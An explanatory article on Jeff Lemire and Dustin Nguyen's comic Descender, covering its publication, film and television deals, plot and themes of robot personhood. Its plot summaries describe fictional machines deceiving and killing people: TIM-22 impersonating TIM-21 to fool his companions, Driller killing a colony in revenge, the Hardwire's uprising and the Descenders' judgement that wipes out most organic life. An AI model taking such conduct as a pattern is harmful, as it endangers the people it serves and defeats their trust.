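# Descender, Jeff Lemire and Dustin Nguyen's comic about a robot boy in a galaxy that destroys robots

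## The comic, its makers and its galaxy

*Descender* is a science fiction comic about a robot boy in a galaxy whose peoples have turned on their robots. Jeff Lemire wrote it, Dustin Nguyen painted it in watercolour, and the American publisher Image Comics published its 32 issues between 4 March 2015 and 25 July 2018. The boy, TIM-21, is a companion robot, designed to live with people and adapt emotionally to them, and his line is the most advanced of its kind. At the start of the story, he wakes in a dead mining colony ten years after giant machines attacked the inhabited worlds, and people across the galaxy are soon hunting him.

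A sequel, *Ascender*, in which magic has replaced machines, ran for 18 issues from April 2019 to August 2021. Image gave the last issue an alternative cover titled *Descender* #50. Numbering the two series together is fair, since one story runs through both.

### Two makers and 32 issues

Lemire was a line cook in Toronto around 2002, according to an interviewer at the Chicago Review of Books (2017). By the time he began *Descender*, he had written and drawn several books. These included *Essex County*, a trilogy about the part of Ontario where he grew up. RightsDesk's catalogue also lists *The Underwater Welder* and two series for DC Comics' Vertigo imprint, *Sweet Tooth* and *Trillium*. *Descender* was the first ongoing series of his own that someone else drew. Den of Geek's *Descender #1 (Image Comics) review* called this "a creative leap into Dustin Nguyen's arms". It described the combination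 of a spare writer and cold space with warm watercolours as odd in theory, but found that it worked.

Nguyen, born in 1976, came to *Descender* from superhero comics. He had drawn for DC and its WildStorm line since 2000, most visibly on Batman titles such as *Detective Comics* and *Streets of Gotham*. He also co-wrote and drew *Li'l Gotham*, a gentle all-ages version of Batman's city. Bleeding Cool's *Lemire And Nguyen's Descender Optioned By Sony* reports that by early 2015 *Li'l Gotham* had its own line of toys based on his designs.

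News of the series came from the San Diego comics convention in July 2014. The first issue went on sale in March 2015, with 30 pages of story for $2.99, according to Comic Previews' *Descender #1*. That listing labels the comic "Mature", while Simon & Schuster's *Descender Volume 6* recommends the final volume for readers aged 13 to 16. The series was nominally monthly, but its 32 issues took 41 months to come out. The last six did come out monthly, from February to July 2018, according to the dates on Image Comics' *Descender #32*.

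Image collected the issues in six volumes: *Tin Stars*, *Machine Moon*, *Singularities*, *Orbital Mechanics*, *Rise of the Robots* and *The Machine War*. The sixth, with issues 27 to 32, appeared on 25 September 2018, two months after the series ended.

Nguyen won an Eisner Award, the best-known prize in American comics, for his painting on *Descender* in 2016. He won it again in 2019 for the issues of the comic's final year, according to Comic-Con's official list, *Past Recipients 2010s*, though accounts of the series often mention only the first award. Two of Lemire's other comics, *Black Hammer* and *Gideon Falls*, each made with a different artist, won the Eisner for Best New Series in 2017 and 2019 respectively.

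### The attack and the culls

Before the attack, life on the nine core worlds is comfortable. They share a government, the United Galactic Council (UGC), with its capital on the planet Niyrata. Their citizens use robots for nearly everything. Patrick Hester, who reviewed the first volume for Kirkus Reviews, lists robots that serve as pets, companions and industrial workers.

Issue 1 opens on Niyrata just before all this ends. The UGC sends for Jin Quon, its leading expert on robots, because something has appeared over all nine worlds at once. According to Comic Crusaders' *Descender #1* (2015), catastrophe strikes before Quon can find out what it is. The things in orbit are planet-sized robots, which attack and then leave after the UGC strikes back. The survivors name them Harvesters. Nobody knows where they came from or whether they will return, and Lemire doesn't reveal until late in the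 series that they came from an ancient race of machines called the Descenders.

Sources differ on how many people die. Contributors to the fan wiki TV Tropes put the dead at billions in a single day, while the summary in *Descender (2015)*, on the comics database VerseDB, gives the figure as millions. Neither source is strong, but billions fits better with a simultaneous attack on nine populous worlds.

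The survivors cannot reach the Harvesters, so they turn on the robots at home. Organics, the story's term for living beings of any species, destroy huge numbers of robots on the core worlds and beyond in the robot culls. Publishers Weekly's *Descender, Vol. 1* (2015) uses the phrase "anti-robot pogrom", and Hester attributes the killing to fear and hysteria. The robots that organics destroy are household pets, nannies and miners, not the Harvesters, which arrived from outside and then retreated. /Film's *'Descender' And 'Ascender' Sci-Fi Comic Books Are Getting Turned Into A TV Series* (2020) mixes up the two groups when it sums up the background as a robot uprising after which the machines retreated into space.

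Ten years later, hatred of robots has led to a ban on androids. People destroy robots on sight, and bounty hunters make a living hunting those that remain.

TIM-21's makers programmed him as a playmate for Andy, a miner's son in a remote colony. Flashbacks in the first volume show him arriving there and winning over the family and then the neighbours. After that he sleeps for ten years, which is probably why he survives the culls, and wakes knowing nothing of what has happened. The colonists are dead and the family is gone. He walks through the ruins past mummified bodies, accompanied by Bandit, a small robot dog, and soon also by Driller, a big, clumsy mining robot. Like a lost child, he calls for help, and the rest of the galaxy learns from the call that he exists.

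### Who wants TIM-21, and for what

Any working robot would attract hunters, but armies pursue TIM-21 because his codex matches that of the Harvesters. A codex is the code at a robot's core, and in the story it works much like an animal's DNA. The Publishers Weekly reviewer described the two codices as identical, while the Major Spoilers reviewer (2015), who had only the first issue to go on, wrote more loosely of a link.

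The people chasing the robot boy reason that he and the Harvesters probably share an origin because they share a code. Since the Harvesters are out of reach, he is the best evidence anyone has of who built them, and perhaps of how to stop them or build another. The culls have made him more valuable, because organics have spent ten years destroying other robots that somebody might have examined.

What is left of the UGC acts first, sending Captain Telsa, a soldier who survived the Harvester attack and whose father heads the council, to bring TIM-21 back to Niyrata. Her subordinate Tullis and Quon go with her. Quon was once admired as the father of modern robotics, but the attack ruined his reputation. Hester thinks Quon sees an opportunity in TIM-21 without knowing what it will turn out to be. That seems right, since he has a reputation to rebuild and a good deal to hide.

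The council at first wants answers, but by the sixth volume it has built its own Harvester as a weapon and needs TIM-21 to operate it. Telsa has to decide whether to hand him to her father for a war on the machines or let him go and try to stop the fighting. The Quill to Live's reviewer thought the part around that choice was the best of the ending (*Descender Volume 6*, 2021).

Scrappers are bounty hunters who destroy robots for pay, and TIM-21's parts alone are worth a small fortune. They are the first to land in answer to his call for help, and AIPT's *Is It Good?* (2015) describes most of issue 2 as a chase in which they pursue TIM-21 and Bandit through the ruined colony.

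Andy, the boy TIM-21 was built for, survived the loss of the colony. He grew up during the ten years TIM-21 missed and became a scrapper, hunting robots for a living. When he learns that TIM-21 is awake, he sets out after him too, but he wants his brother back.

Two more powers take opposite sides in the conflict between organics and machines. The Gnishians, ruled by their king, Lord S'Lok, are devoted to wiping out robots, and they see TIM-21 above all as another robot to destroy. In the publisher's blurb for issue 31, which Comic Previews reprints, S'Lok is a possible "wildcard" in the final crisis. The Hardwire is the armed resistance of the surviving robots, led by the robot Psius. Its members have every reason to want TIM-21 alive, since his codex may connect them to the most powerful machines anyone has ever seen. McNeil, who reviewed the last volume for the site Slings & Arrows, describes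 the Hardwire as a driving force in the open war between machines and organics.

Hardly any of these parties asks TIM-21 what he wants. In the first volume that is mainly to find Andy.

### Film and television

Sony Pictures bought the film rights to *Descender* before the first issue came out. Lemire (2015) posted the announcement, *SONY PICTURES PICKS UP LEMIRE AND NGUYEN's DESCENDER*, on his blog on 29 January 2015, five weeks before issue 1. It named Josh Bratman as producer and Lemire and Nguyen as executive producers, and it included praise from advance readers. One of them, Damon Lindelof, co-creator of the television series *Lost*, was already guessing at where the Harvesters came from. Other studios had also wanted the rights. About a year later, Sony hired Jesse Wigutow to write the screenplay, The Beat reported. The film was still in development in April 2017, but it never reached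 cinemas.

In June 2020 Lark Productions, a Vancouver company part-owned by NBCUniversal's international studio, acquired the exclusive television rights to both *Descender* and *Ascender*. Lemire and Nguyen were again to be executive producers, this time with Lark's president, Erin Haskett, according to Playback's *Lark Productions acquires TV rights to sci-fi comic series*. No showrunner or broadcaster was announced.

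Reports disagree about what had happened to Sony's rights by then. SuperHeroHype's *Lark Productions Will Adapt Image Comics' Descender and Ascender* said the film "fell apart." ComicBook.com's *Jeff Lemire's Descender and Ascender Optioned for Television* said the rights had "presumably" gone back to the makers, and the collectors' site Comics Heating Up stated as fact that Sony's option had expired. But Weiss, in Syfy's news column *WIRE Buzz*, wrote as if Sony still owned the rights and a film was still possible. Dark Horizons' *"Descender," "Ascender" Becoming A TV Series* also treated the film and the television series as separate projects.

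Some of the confusion may come from the word "option". An option gives a studio a limited time to go ahead and then expires, while an outright purchase does not necessarily expire. Sony announced that it was acquiring the rights, but headline writers at the time called the deal an option. Lark's deal does not show whether Sony's rights lapsed, because Lark's covered television and Sony's covered film, and different companies can hold the two. A lapse is quite likely after five years without a film, but the evidence for it is a presumption and a line on a collectors' site.

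Neither project appears to have produced a film or series by late 2026. Arrant's *Jeff Lemire & Dustin Nguyen return to Descender for new art book* still described the television series as in development some years after the deal.

### Later work

Nguyen and Lemire self-published *The Art of Descender* through the crowdfunding site Zoop. The book is an oversized hardcover of at least 128 pages, with covers, sketches, process drawings and a foreword by Lemire. According to its campaign page, the project raised $47,835 from 254 supporters against a target of $15,000. Backers bought nine of the ten handmade Bandit pillows at $150 each. Nguyen and Lemire planned to ship in February or March 2025 and allowed about five months for printing and delivery, which places the campaign in the autumn of 2024.

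Since *Ascender*, the two have made *Robin & Batman* for DC and *Little Monsters* for Image. Their newest series, *Crowbound*, is about a mother who makes a pact with an ancient Scarecrow Queen to keep the government from taking her daughter. When they announced it at New York Comic Con in October 2025, Lemire compared it to their first series, calling it "something huge in scope like Descender was" (Smash Pages, *NYCC*, 2025). By June 2026 he was calling it the darkest book the pair had done (Conskipper, *Jeff Lemire and Dustin Nguyen New Ongoing Image Comics Series 'Crowbound'*, 2026). Image first planned to launch it in March 2026 but moved it to 2 September, the date given in Bleeding Cool's *Jeff Lemire And Dustin Nguyen Reunite At Image Comics For Crowbound*. Hurst gave the first issue a glowing review two days before the launch (*'CROWBOUND #1' Review*, 2026).

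## How the story presents robots as persons

TIM-21 becomes Andy's brother over time. Quon designed him to be highly empathetic, according to Admirand's *Sacrificial Love (Of Cyborgs, Saviors, and Driller, a Real Robot Killer)* (2025). Life in the colony then changes him so much that AIPT's reviewer, judging from the flashbacks in issue 2, thought he was almost human by the time he went to sleep.

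Ten years later that bond still drives nearly everything he does. In issue 4 Telsa asks him to help the UGC understand the Harvesters, and he wants only her help finding Andy in return. In issue 11 he mistakes another robot for Bandit and admits he misses his dog and his family. PopOptiq's *Descender #11* suggests that getting them back matters more to him than saving the world. But he also saves people. In issue 25, because Telsa is in danger, he confronts a robot that almost killed him at their last meeting. Irwin (2017), in *Tim-21 Goes Full Hero in Descender 25*, sees him growing up here, as the sweetness that used to get TIM-21 into trouble now gives him the nerve to act.

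TIM-21 behaves like someone who loves his family, but companion robots are made to behave that way, and one that missed its owner would be working as designed. His appearance also encourages readers to see him as a person. Irwin admits to feeling protective of him from the start, partly because of Nguyen's "adorable" design. Readers who took to his face in issue 1 had decided he was a person before they saw much evidence.

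### Two robots of the same model

TIM-22 has the same face and design as TIM-21, but tries to murder him. Issue 12 explains why. TIM-22's first owner repeatedly abused him, and Bounding Into Comics' *Comic Book Review* (2016) describes man and robot as equally afraid of each other. The Harvester attack and the culls followed. Larson (2016), in *Comic Book Review*, describes the result as a dependent, violent and paranoid little robot. Psius eventually gave him a refuge and probably the first affection he had known.

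When the Hardwire gives TIM-21 a lot of attention, TIM-22 fears losing Psius. TIM-22 tells TIM-21 that he is jealous, which sounds like ordinary childishness, and then attacks him at the end of issue 11.

In issue 18 TIM-22 leaves TIM-21 for dead and escapes from the Hardwire's base with Telsa and Quon. He has altered his appearance to pass as TIM-21, so it seems that TIM-21 killed him and escaped. He imitates TIM-21 by asking whether Telsa is all right, but he also shoots his way through the guards, which is out of character for TIM-21. In Spencer and Ryan D.'s *Descender 18* (2017), Spencer wondered whether TIM-22 could stay bitter while imitating "the sweetest bot in the galaxy".

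By the start of issue 22, Telsa is drowning in the ocean of the planet Mata, while the real TIM-21, alive after all, is a prisoner of the Hardwire. Quon pulls her out and revives her in issue 23. TIM-22, so badly damaged that he is holding his own head in his hands, then attacks Quon in front of her (Desaulniers and Irwin 2017, *Descender 23*). According to the publisher's blurb on Apple Books, TIM-21 and Telsa make a last stand in *Descender #26*. TV Tropes reports that TIM-21 cuts off TIM-22's head and Telsa stamps on it. It doesn't give the issue, but this probably happens in #26.

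TIM-21 and TIM-22 share a design, so the design can't explain why TIM-21 is kind and TIM-22 is a killer. The obvious explanation is their homes. The design does seem to make them both need somebody. TIM-21 has Andy and TIM-22 has Psius, and each robot will go to great lengths not to lose him.

Comparing TIM-21 with TIM-22 doesn't isolate the effect of upbringing, because TIM-21 slept through the culls and TIM-22 was awake for them. Nobody knows how sweet TIM-21 would be after ten years of people trying to destroy him. Luck may also have played a part, since TV Tropes' contributors think TIM-22's owner was starting to treat him better just as the Harvesters arrived. Admirand leaves more room for choice, writing that TIM-22 has rebelled against his compassionate programming and that meeting him shows TIM-21 he could do the same. These explanations are compatible, since a bad upbringing can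 make kindness harder without making it impossible. Bounding Into Comics' reviewer felt for TIM-22 but still couldn't root for him. Larson thought the flashback would have worked better before the attack.

The impersonation also causes trouble for TIM-21. If a robot who means Telsa harm can fuss over her well enough to fool both her and Quon, who created the model, then fussing over people proves rather little. (They were running for their lives at the time, which must have helped.)

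### Driller's confession

Driller is a huge mining robot who wasn't designed to be lovable. He refers to himself by name, says he hates humans, and keeps shouting that he is "a real killer", which sounds like a boast for fifteen issues.

Issue 16 goes back to Driller's years in the colony where Andy lived. He and another robot, Scoops, arrive with a new personality upgrade from Quon's company. Their boss, Henry Tusk, names them after their jobs, works them for five years and never repairs them. At night, when they should be charging, they talk. Scoops tells Driller that he matters to him, and Driller learns to make jokes about humans. Then Scoops, by now falling apart, misses a gas leak. Tusk, who has six children to support and is afraid of losing his job, smashes Scoops while Driller tries to stop him. Moments later other miners arrive with news of an attack on Niyrata and an order to evacuate.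 Driller bores into the gas, killing everyone still in the colony, including Andy's mother, who had got her son out and gone back to help the others.

Tusk destroys a robot named Scoops, and another robot, Driller, kills a whole colony in revenge. Ryan D. and Spencer (2016), in *Descender 16*, disagree about Tusk. Ryan D. points out that nobody gets angry at a man for kicking a jackhammer. Spencer replies that Driller and Scoops have feelings and ambitions, which makes them slaves, and that Driller's attack was inevitable. Spencer seems right to call them slaves, but "inevitable" goes too far, since Driller himself never claims that he had no choice.

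Once Andy joins the group, Driller goes quiet and moans in his sleep. In issue 19 he shuts himself in the ship's airlock, apologises to Effie and Bandit, and tells Andy what he did. Andy thinks he is bragging again until Driller mentions the gas. Driller says he is sure Andy's mother was a good human, and he wants Andy to throw him into space: "Now Driller's the one that gotta pay." Andy does so despite Effie's protests.

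Accounts differ on who was responsible for Driller's ejection through the airlock. Snyder, in *Descender #24*, writes that Driller ejected himself, while TV Tropes says Andy wasted no time in ejecting him. Admirand, who quotes the dialogue, writes that Driller chose the airlock and pleaded, and that Andy finally opened it. Andy had scrapped robots for years as dangerous junk, but this time he punishes one for a crime after it confesses. He thus treats Driller as a person responsible for his actions, not as a tool.

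Driller's guilt is better evidence of a person than TIM-21's affection, because nobody had any use for it. A family will pay for a robot that loves their son, but no mining company wants a drill that feels guilty about something it did ten years ago. Guilt also requires more of him, since he has to remember the act as his own, understand that the people he killed mattered, and believe that he could have left the gas alone. He gains nothing by confessing, because Andy didn't suspect him. TIM-21's love may be just as real, but it is harder to distinguish from what he was built to do.

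Mizerd, the old wizard who finds Driller after he lands on the planetoid Woch, is sceptical of robots' feelings. Driller is refusing oil so that his joints will seize up and he will die. Mizerd complains that robots have been "a bunch of drama bots" ever since Quon's personality upgrades, which implies that Driller's guilt is a side effect of the upgrades. That may be true, but it took Driller years of living with others, some of them kind, to feel this guilty, and people develop a conscience in much the same way.

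Driller feels guilty but is still violent. In issue 24, goblins attack with bombs that supposedly turn a victim's soul into a ghost. Driller shouts that he has no soul and tears the goblins apart, enjoying it. Snyder found more remorse in him than most people would show, and The Fandom Post's *Descender #24 Review* (2017) says his simple speech makes clear how unhappy he is with himself.

### The robot afterlife

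TIM-21's system fails at the end of issue 2, and in issue 3 he finds himself in a wasteland full of other robots. One is Eraz, a kitchen robot that humans destroyed after the Harvester attack. A huge crowd of destroyed robots, who call themselves the Harvested, beg him to find and save them. When Quon gets him running again, TIM-21 describes this, and Quon reminds him that he cannot dream. Comic Crusaders' *Descender #3* interpreted the scene as a question about whether consciousness is unique to humans and what machine consciousness would be like.

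If Quon is right, TIM-21 must have been in contact with something. Larson reports that in issue 11 the Hardwire thinks it was a lost server holding the memories of dead robots. TV Tropes' contributors treat that as the true explanation, which would mean that robots have no heaven and only their memories are kept.

Whether anyone has survived in a backup depends on what the server is doing. If it only stores records, Eraz is gone and only a detailed record of Eraz's life remains. But the Harvested talk, know what happened to them, and want to get out, which stored records can't do. Either the server is running these minds, or TIM-21's own mind gave voices to the files, which a robot with that much empathy might well do.

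A running copy of Eraz may not be Eraz. If the server had made the copy and the humans had then left the robot in the kitchen unharmed, there would be two robots with the same memories, and the one in the kitchen would still be Eraz. So perhaps the humans did kill Eraz, and TIM-21 met somebody else who remembers being Eraz. The doubt comes from the loss of Eraz's body rather than the gap in time, since nobody doubts that TIM-21, who kept his body, is the same robot after ten years asleep.

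*Ascender* comes closer to an answer, suggesting that a robot's identity lies in his memories. Kanto, a vampire hunter, mourns a murdered wife and children until he discovers that he is a robot and that his memories of them are false. He later saves TIM-21 by letting TIM-21's memories replace his own, and TIM-21 goes on living in Kanto's adult body. Admirand finds this sacrifice troubling because Kanto had become someone of value, whatever his past. The objection seems fair, because if TIM-21 survives through his memories, then Kanto died when his own were overwritten.

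The culls are still just as serious, because the people who destroyed Eraz weren't relying on a backup, and the Harvested can't leave without help.

### Settings and tools

Early on, Telsa treats TIM-21's feelings as an equipment fault. According to TV Tropes, people like her are quick to tell him to turn down his emotion settings. Those settings must act on something, and a sedative can reduce a person's fear without showing that the fear was fake. But a grieving child can't halve the grief on request, and if TIM-21 can, his feelings seem more like outputs than experiences. Who controls the settings matters more. If other people can order him to care less about Andy, his loyalty isn't entirely his own.

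Driller's personality came with an upgrade, so presumably some machines in this galaxy never got that upgrade. Many of its robots stay in the background as tools. Andy once infers from a greenhouse without irrigation pipes that a remote colony is using robots to water its plants. Admirand points out that even Andy's mother, who was kind to TIM-21, regarded Driller and Scoops as disposable. The comic can be just as careless with robots that might have had friends like Scoops. Ryan D. enjoyed the page in issue 18 where TIM-22 tears through the Hardwire's "robot red shirts", a name taken from *Star Trek*'s expendable crewmen.

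Admirand considers Driller and TIM-21 full persons for many reasons, including their agency, awareness of death, shame and wish to do better. These reasons fit Driller well. But Admirand also admits to a bias from watching R2-D2 and Wall-E, and assumes that robots could have rights. Most readers probably come to *Descender* with the same bias.

### Andy, Telsa and Effie

Andy loved one robot, but he sets out to destroy the others. At fourteen he decides to leave the orphanage where he has lived since the attack and become a scrapper, because "the robbies have to pay for what they did" ("robbie" is a local slur for a robot). Effie, another orphan, goes with him and later marries him. Robert Larson, in *Descender #15*, calls Andy's obsession pathological, a search for revenge that destroys his own life. It turns out that a robot did kill his mother, but Andy spends years punishing other robots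 without knowing this.

According to TV Tropes, the sight of TIM-21 brings Andy to his senses, but the later issues show a slower change. In issue 18 his partner Blugger, a Gnishian, confronts him about where he stands, and Andy tentatively sides with the scrappers. In issue 19 he ejects Driller. Snyder was surprised to find Effie still wearing down Andy's hostility as late as issue 29. Andy finally reaches TIM-21 in issue 30 and hugs him, and Irwin takes the hug as Andy's final decision about how he feels. Desaulniers asks in *Family in Descender 29* whether a family can include robots, and Andy now thinks it can include at least this one.

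Telsa's mother died in the Harvester attack as the two tried to flee. Telsa is lying when she promises TIM-21 that she will look for Andy. She tells Quon that Andy is dead and that a promise to a machine is irrelevant, as Larson (2015) recounts in *Comic Book Review*. By issue 11, PopOptiq's reviewer saw real concern behind her hard manner. When she meets TIM-21 again on Mata, she hugs him and admits that she missed him, even though by then she has travelled with TIM-22, who gave her good reason to return to her old opinion of robots.

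Effie changes her mind about robots in general, in stages that Spencer and Ryan D. (2016) trace in *Descender 15*. As a scrapper, she accepts destroying the Hardwire's fighters but not simple breeding robots, and she leaves Andy when he insists on killing robots that aren't built for war. A year later, she is protesting against the destruction of any robot and calling it murder. At a protest, a Gnishian attacks her and she falls into a melting pit. She survives with robotic parts, joins a group of cyborgs called the Between, and takes the name Queen Between. She sided with the robots before she had any robotic parts, so self-interest can't explain her change of mind.

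Organics and robots both see cyborgs as freaks. The Gnishians attack the Between and wipe most of them out. The Hardwire also cares about purity, and in issue 11 one of its robots threatens to shoot Quon just for comparing robots to humans. Effie shares some of this prejudice. She makes Andy use her "artificial name", and Admirand thinks she comes to hate flesh much as Andy hated machines. But she also tells Andy that "machine life is still life", and she applies this even to Driller, arguing against opening the airlock when he has just confessed to killing a whole colony.

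## Where the Harvesters came from, and what revenge leads to

The sixth volume opens 4,000 years before the main story. After leaving the present on a cliffhanger, Lemire and Nguyen used the next two issues, 27 and 28, titled "Old Worlds", to explain the Harvesters.

On the planet Ostrakon, where most people keep to old gods and customs, Professor Osris has spent his life preparing to go into space. He finally goes, taking his apprentice Kelik. Near another planet they meet a Harvester, which lets them aboard and then jumps to a world far from home. The beings who live there are inorganic and older than any life on Ostrakon. Comic Watch's *Descender #27* points out that although Osris values Kelik's devotion to science, he is the first to call on an old god of hope when trouble comes.

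In *Descender #27*, Snyder wondered why these two got a peaceful welcome when the Harvesters seem to destroy all other organic life. The timing is probably the reason. According to AIPT's *Descender #28 Review*, this was the Harvesters' first visit, so organics hadn't yet offended whoever sent them.

### The machines that came first

In issue 28 Osris learns who built the Harvesters. His journal moves quickly through the time he and Kelik spend living on plants they grow in their ship, and Kelik dies. Their hosts are an advanced race of machines who call themselves Descenders because they say all life descended from them. The comic takes its title from their name, though the word would more naturally mean a descendant and so fits TIM-21 better than it fits them.

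Snyder puts "supposedly" in front of the Descenders' claim, which seems wise. If they are right, organics didn't invent robots and may owe their own existence to machines. TIM-21's codex is good evidence that his model came from the Descenders, but it doesn't show that every robot did, and only the Descenders' word supports the idea that living things came from them. They also have a reason to believe it, because being everybody's parents gives them some excuse for punishing people. The reviewer at Black Nerd Problems wasn't sure that Lemire would ever settle whether humans or machines came first. It also isn't clear who made the Descenders, if anybody did.

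### What Quon stole

An ancient robot connects Osris's time with TIM-21's. According to Black Nerd Problems' *Descender #29 Review*, it was created on Ostrakon thousands of years ago as a test. Nguyen paints it as a transparent, glowing figure, part man and part machine. In the present, it is under the sea on the planet Mata with Dr. Solomon, Quon's former mentor.

According to AIPT, issue 6 had already spent three quarters of its pages on how Quon became the leader in robotics, which he did through theft. TV Tropes describes him betraying Solomon and stealing his research, while Comic Watch's *Descender #30* describes him stealing technology from the ancient robot to create TIM-21. These are probably the same theft, since Solomon's research was presumably on the robot. TIM-21, a child's playmate, has the same codex as machines the size of planets because Quon copied him from something the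 Descenders were responsible for.

The ancient robot and Solomon explain the test to TIM-21, Telsa and Quon. The Descenders let organics have their technology and waited to see how organics would use it. Organics failed by making the machines slaves instead of companions. Comic Watch's account of issue 30 reads as if the machines then died out, but Comic Watch's *Descender #31* makes mankind the victim. The second version makes more sense, because death is also the penalty for failing in the present. "Mankind" presumably means the people of Ostrakon.

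Now the UGC is close to failing too. Quon may have unknowingly entered it in the test by building and selling products that used the Descenders' technology.

### Who struck whom

The violence has seven steps, though the first wasn't a reprisal for anything.

| Who acted | What it answered | Who suffered |
|---|---|---|
| Organics, who used robots as slaves | Nothing the robots had done | Robots |
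| The Descenders, in the first Harvester attack | The mistreatment of robots | People on all nine core worlds, whether or not they had mistreated a robot |
| Organics, in the robot culls | The Harvester attack | Robots that had no part in it |
| The Hardwire, in the uprising of issue 29 | Slavery and the culls | Organics everywhere, beginning with the UGC council |
| The Gnishians, at Mata in issue 31 | The existence of robots, with the uprising as an opportunity | Most of the Hardwire |
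| The Descenders, in the second Harvester attack | The failure to heed the first | Almost everyone on the core worlds |
| The Descenders, who removed the machines | The same failure | Robots with organic friends, and the survivors, who lost their technology |

Most of these attacks hit people or robots who did nothing to provoke them. The attackers choose their victims by kind, organic or machine, so there is always someone left to punish. Driller's revenge on the mining colony worked the same way on a smaller scale. According to TV Tropes, Solomon objects to the word "culls" because it is a polite name for a genocide.

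The Hardwire has the best case for revenge. Its members were enslaved and then hunted, and the Black Nerd Problems reviewer asks who could blame them. McNeil could understand both the robots' wish to make organics suffer and the galaxy's wish to be rid of robots. The council governed during the culls, so an attack on it at least hits some of those responsible. But the Hardwire has fighters in every known human settlement and means to kill all organic life, including the miners' children who grew up with robots and the people who protested with Effie against scrapping them.

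### A warning without an explanation

Issue 29 confirms that the first Harvester attack was meant as a warning to treat robots better. In 2018 Irwin objected, in *Love Doesn’t Conquer All in Descender 32*, that the survivors had no way of knowing this because the Harvesters made no statement. They responded to the massacre with fear and hatred, and it didn't occur to them to reform. Irwin suspects that the Harvesters never learned to communicate with organics because they cared as little for organic lives as most organics did for machines.

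The objection is right about the warning. To change how people behave, a warning has to tell them what they are doing wrong and what to do instead, and they have to believe that stopping will keep them safe. The Harvesters showed only that something enormous could kill everybody. People could have reformed a good deal in the ten years that followed if they had known what to change. The survivors' only clue was that the attackers were robots, and they drew the worst conclusion from it, that they should destroy robots.

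Issue 28 shows that the Descenders could talk to organics, because they had told Osris who they were 4,000 years earlier. Irwin may therefore be wrong that they never learned how, but his charge of indifference gets stronger, since they could have explained themselves and didn't. Snyder also found them ambivalent about the humans' plight when TIM-21 reaches them in issue 29. The Descenders might reply that they had already given organics an explanation, but the UGC could hardly be expected to know what a vanished civilisation had learned four millennia before, especially if the Descenders had destroyed it.

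A better defence, which the Descenders don't seem to offer, is that giving people the answer would have spoiled the test. If people were kind to robots only because a Harvester was watching, their kindness would prove very little. This could justify silence before the attack but not afterwards, when the Descenders wanted organics to change and organics needed to know the answer to do so.

An explanation might still have failed. People who learned that billions had died for the sake of robots could have hated robots even more, and the Gnishians surely would have. The Descenders would have had to protect the robots as well as speak up for them, and they did neither for ten years.

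### TIM-21's plea

By issue 30 all sides are closing in on TIM-21 at Mata. The UGC is threatening everyone with its home-made Harvester, but the Hardwire realizes the threat is a bluff as long as the UGC doesn't have TIM-21. Irwin notes that the Hardwire or S'Lok could also claim the weapon by capturing him. In issue 31 Andy points a gun at Telsa to stop her from delivering TIM-21 to her father. She talks Andy into lowering it, then lets TIM-21 leave with him and Effie anyway.

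They don't get far before a real Harvester takes in their ship. The Descenders tell TIM-21 that organics have failed again and that Harvesters are waiting outside every UGC planet, ready to fire. He replies that organics are learning, but slowly. He shows them his memories of Telsa, Andy and the woman he thinks of as his mother, and asks for a little more time.

It is a good argument. He claims only that some organics have changed and that others could, not that organics have treated robots well. The Descenders are close to agreeing when the Gnishians come out of hyperspace and fire their ultimate weapon.

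According to TV Tropes, the Gnishians hit the Descenders' Harvester. Comic Watch's reviewer writes that they wiped out the Hardwire, and Irwin writes that they annihilated most of it. The two reviewers are almost certainly right that the Gnishians hit the Hardwire. S'Lok had come looking for it after getting its location from Driller's memory, and even in TV Tropes' account, the Hardwire's leader, Psius, screams "no" when the weapon fires. The mistake may have arisen because there were two Harvesters at Mata, one of them the UGC's.

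By destroying the Hardwire, the Gnishians gave the Descenders an example of organics massacring robots, just as TIM-21 was asking for patience. They would have been defending themselves if they had shot at a Harvester that was about to destroy their worlds. Irwin attributes the attack to prejudice and "gleeful evil".

Even so, the Descenders' verdict doesn't follow. TIM-21 never promised that S'Lok would behave. And the robots who died were themselves trying to exterminate organics, so if the Descenders condemn every organic in the galaxy for one massacre, by the same standard they should have condemned the machines for the Hardwire's uprising.

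In issue 32, the Harvesters also turn on TIM-21. Comic Crusaders reports that they regard his humanity as a flaw in his programming and want to correct it. After many issues of other people deciding where he goes, he refuses to take part in a genocide, which The Quill to Live considers the high point of his growth. He gives up his own happiness to try to spare the people he loves, according to Irwin, but the Harvesters still fire.

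Black Nerd Problems calls the result a near-extinction across the galaxy. TV Tropes describes a list of the core worlds' populations, many in the billions, crossed out and replaced by figures of a few hundred thousand at most. On a world of a billion people, that means fewer than one in a thousand survived. Driller saves Andy and Effie, and Effie shields Andy from the vacuum of space with a force field while they declare their love for each other.

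The Descenders then take the machines out of the universe, including TIM-21. This ends the machines' slavery, but it also harms TIM-21, a companion robot, by separating him from Andy two issues after they found each other.

### Ascender

The narrator of that last issue turns out to be Andy and Effie's daughter, Mila, who describes the war as long past. When *Ascender* begins, she is ten and lives with Andy on the planet Sampson, and she resents his insistence that they avoid everyone. The Comics Journal's *Ascender 1* describes Sampson as "cut off from the rest of the galaxy", with its people barely getting by without modern technology.

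Magic returned when the machines disappeared. The galaxy's new ruler, a vampire witch called Mother, governs by sorcery and has her followers root out any remaining technology. Slings & Arrows' *Ascender Compendium/Deluxe Edition* mentions little flying demons that repeat that she is always watching. Organics no longer have robots to mistreat, but their government still hunts machines. Mother has an obvious interest in the ban, since technology is the one kind of power that doesn't come from magic.

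In the first volume, *The Haunted Galaxy*, Bandit, a working robot dog and therefore contraband, turns up on Sampson and seems to know the way to TIM-21. Andy and Mila ask Telsa for help, but she refuses until she sees the dog. Meanwhile, according to You Don't Read Comics' *Ascender #5*, a psychic shows Mother a vision of Mila and Bandit, and Mother's forces attack just as Bandit starts to show the others where to go.

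The attack splits the family. In the second volume, *The Dead Sea*, Mila travels with Telsa and Telsa's first mate, Helda. Andy finds Effie, but she is now a vampire. By issue 10, husband and wife are trying to kill each other, according to the publisher's summary in The Fandom Post's *Ascender #10 Review* (2020). Mother also gains a rival, her even more frightening sister.

Mila next meets Driller and the wizard Mizerd. According to Fanbase Press, Mizerd had used magic to hide Driller when the Descenders took the other robots. The two left Woch when Mother's hunters got too close, and went to Sampson to wait. Mizerd didn't know what they were waiting for until he saw Mila.

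That reunion opens the third volume, *The Digital Mage*. Mother and her sister are now also looking for TIM-21, because they think he can lead them to the source of all magic (Comic Watch's *Ascender #15* traces this to issue 12). Mila's group escapes from Sampson and heads for Phages, which Helda calls a "ghost planet" (Monkeys Fighting Robots' *ASCENDER #13*). In issue 14 the heroes and Mother's forces converge on Dirishu, the mining moon where TIM-21 first woke up, and he reappears on the volume's last page.

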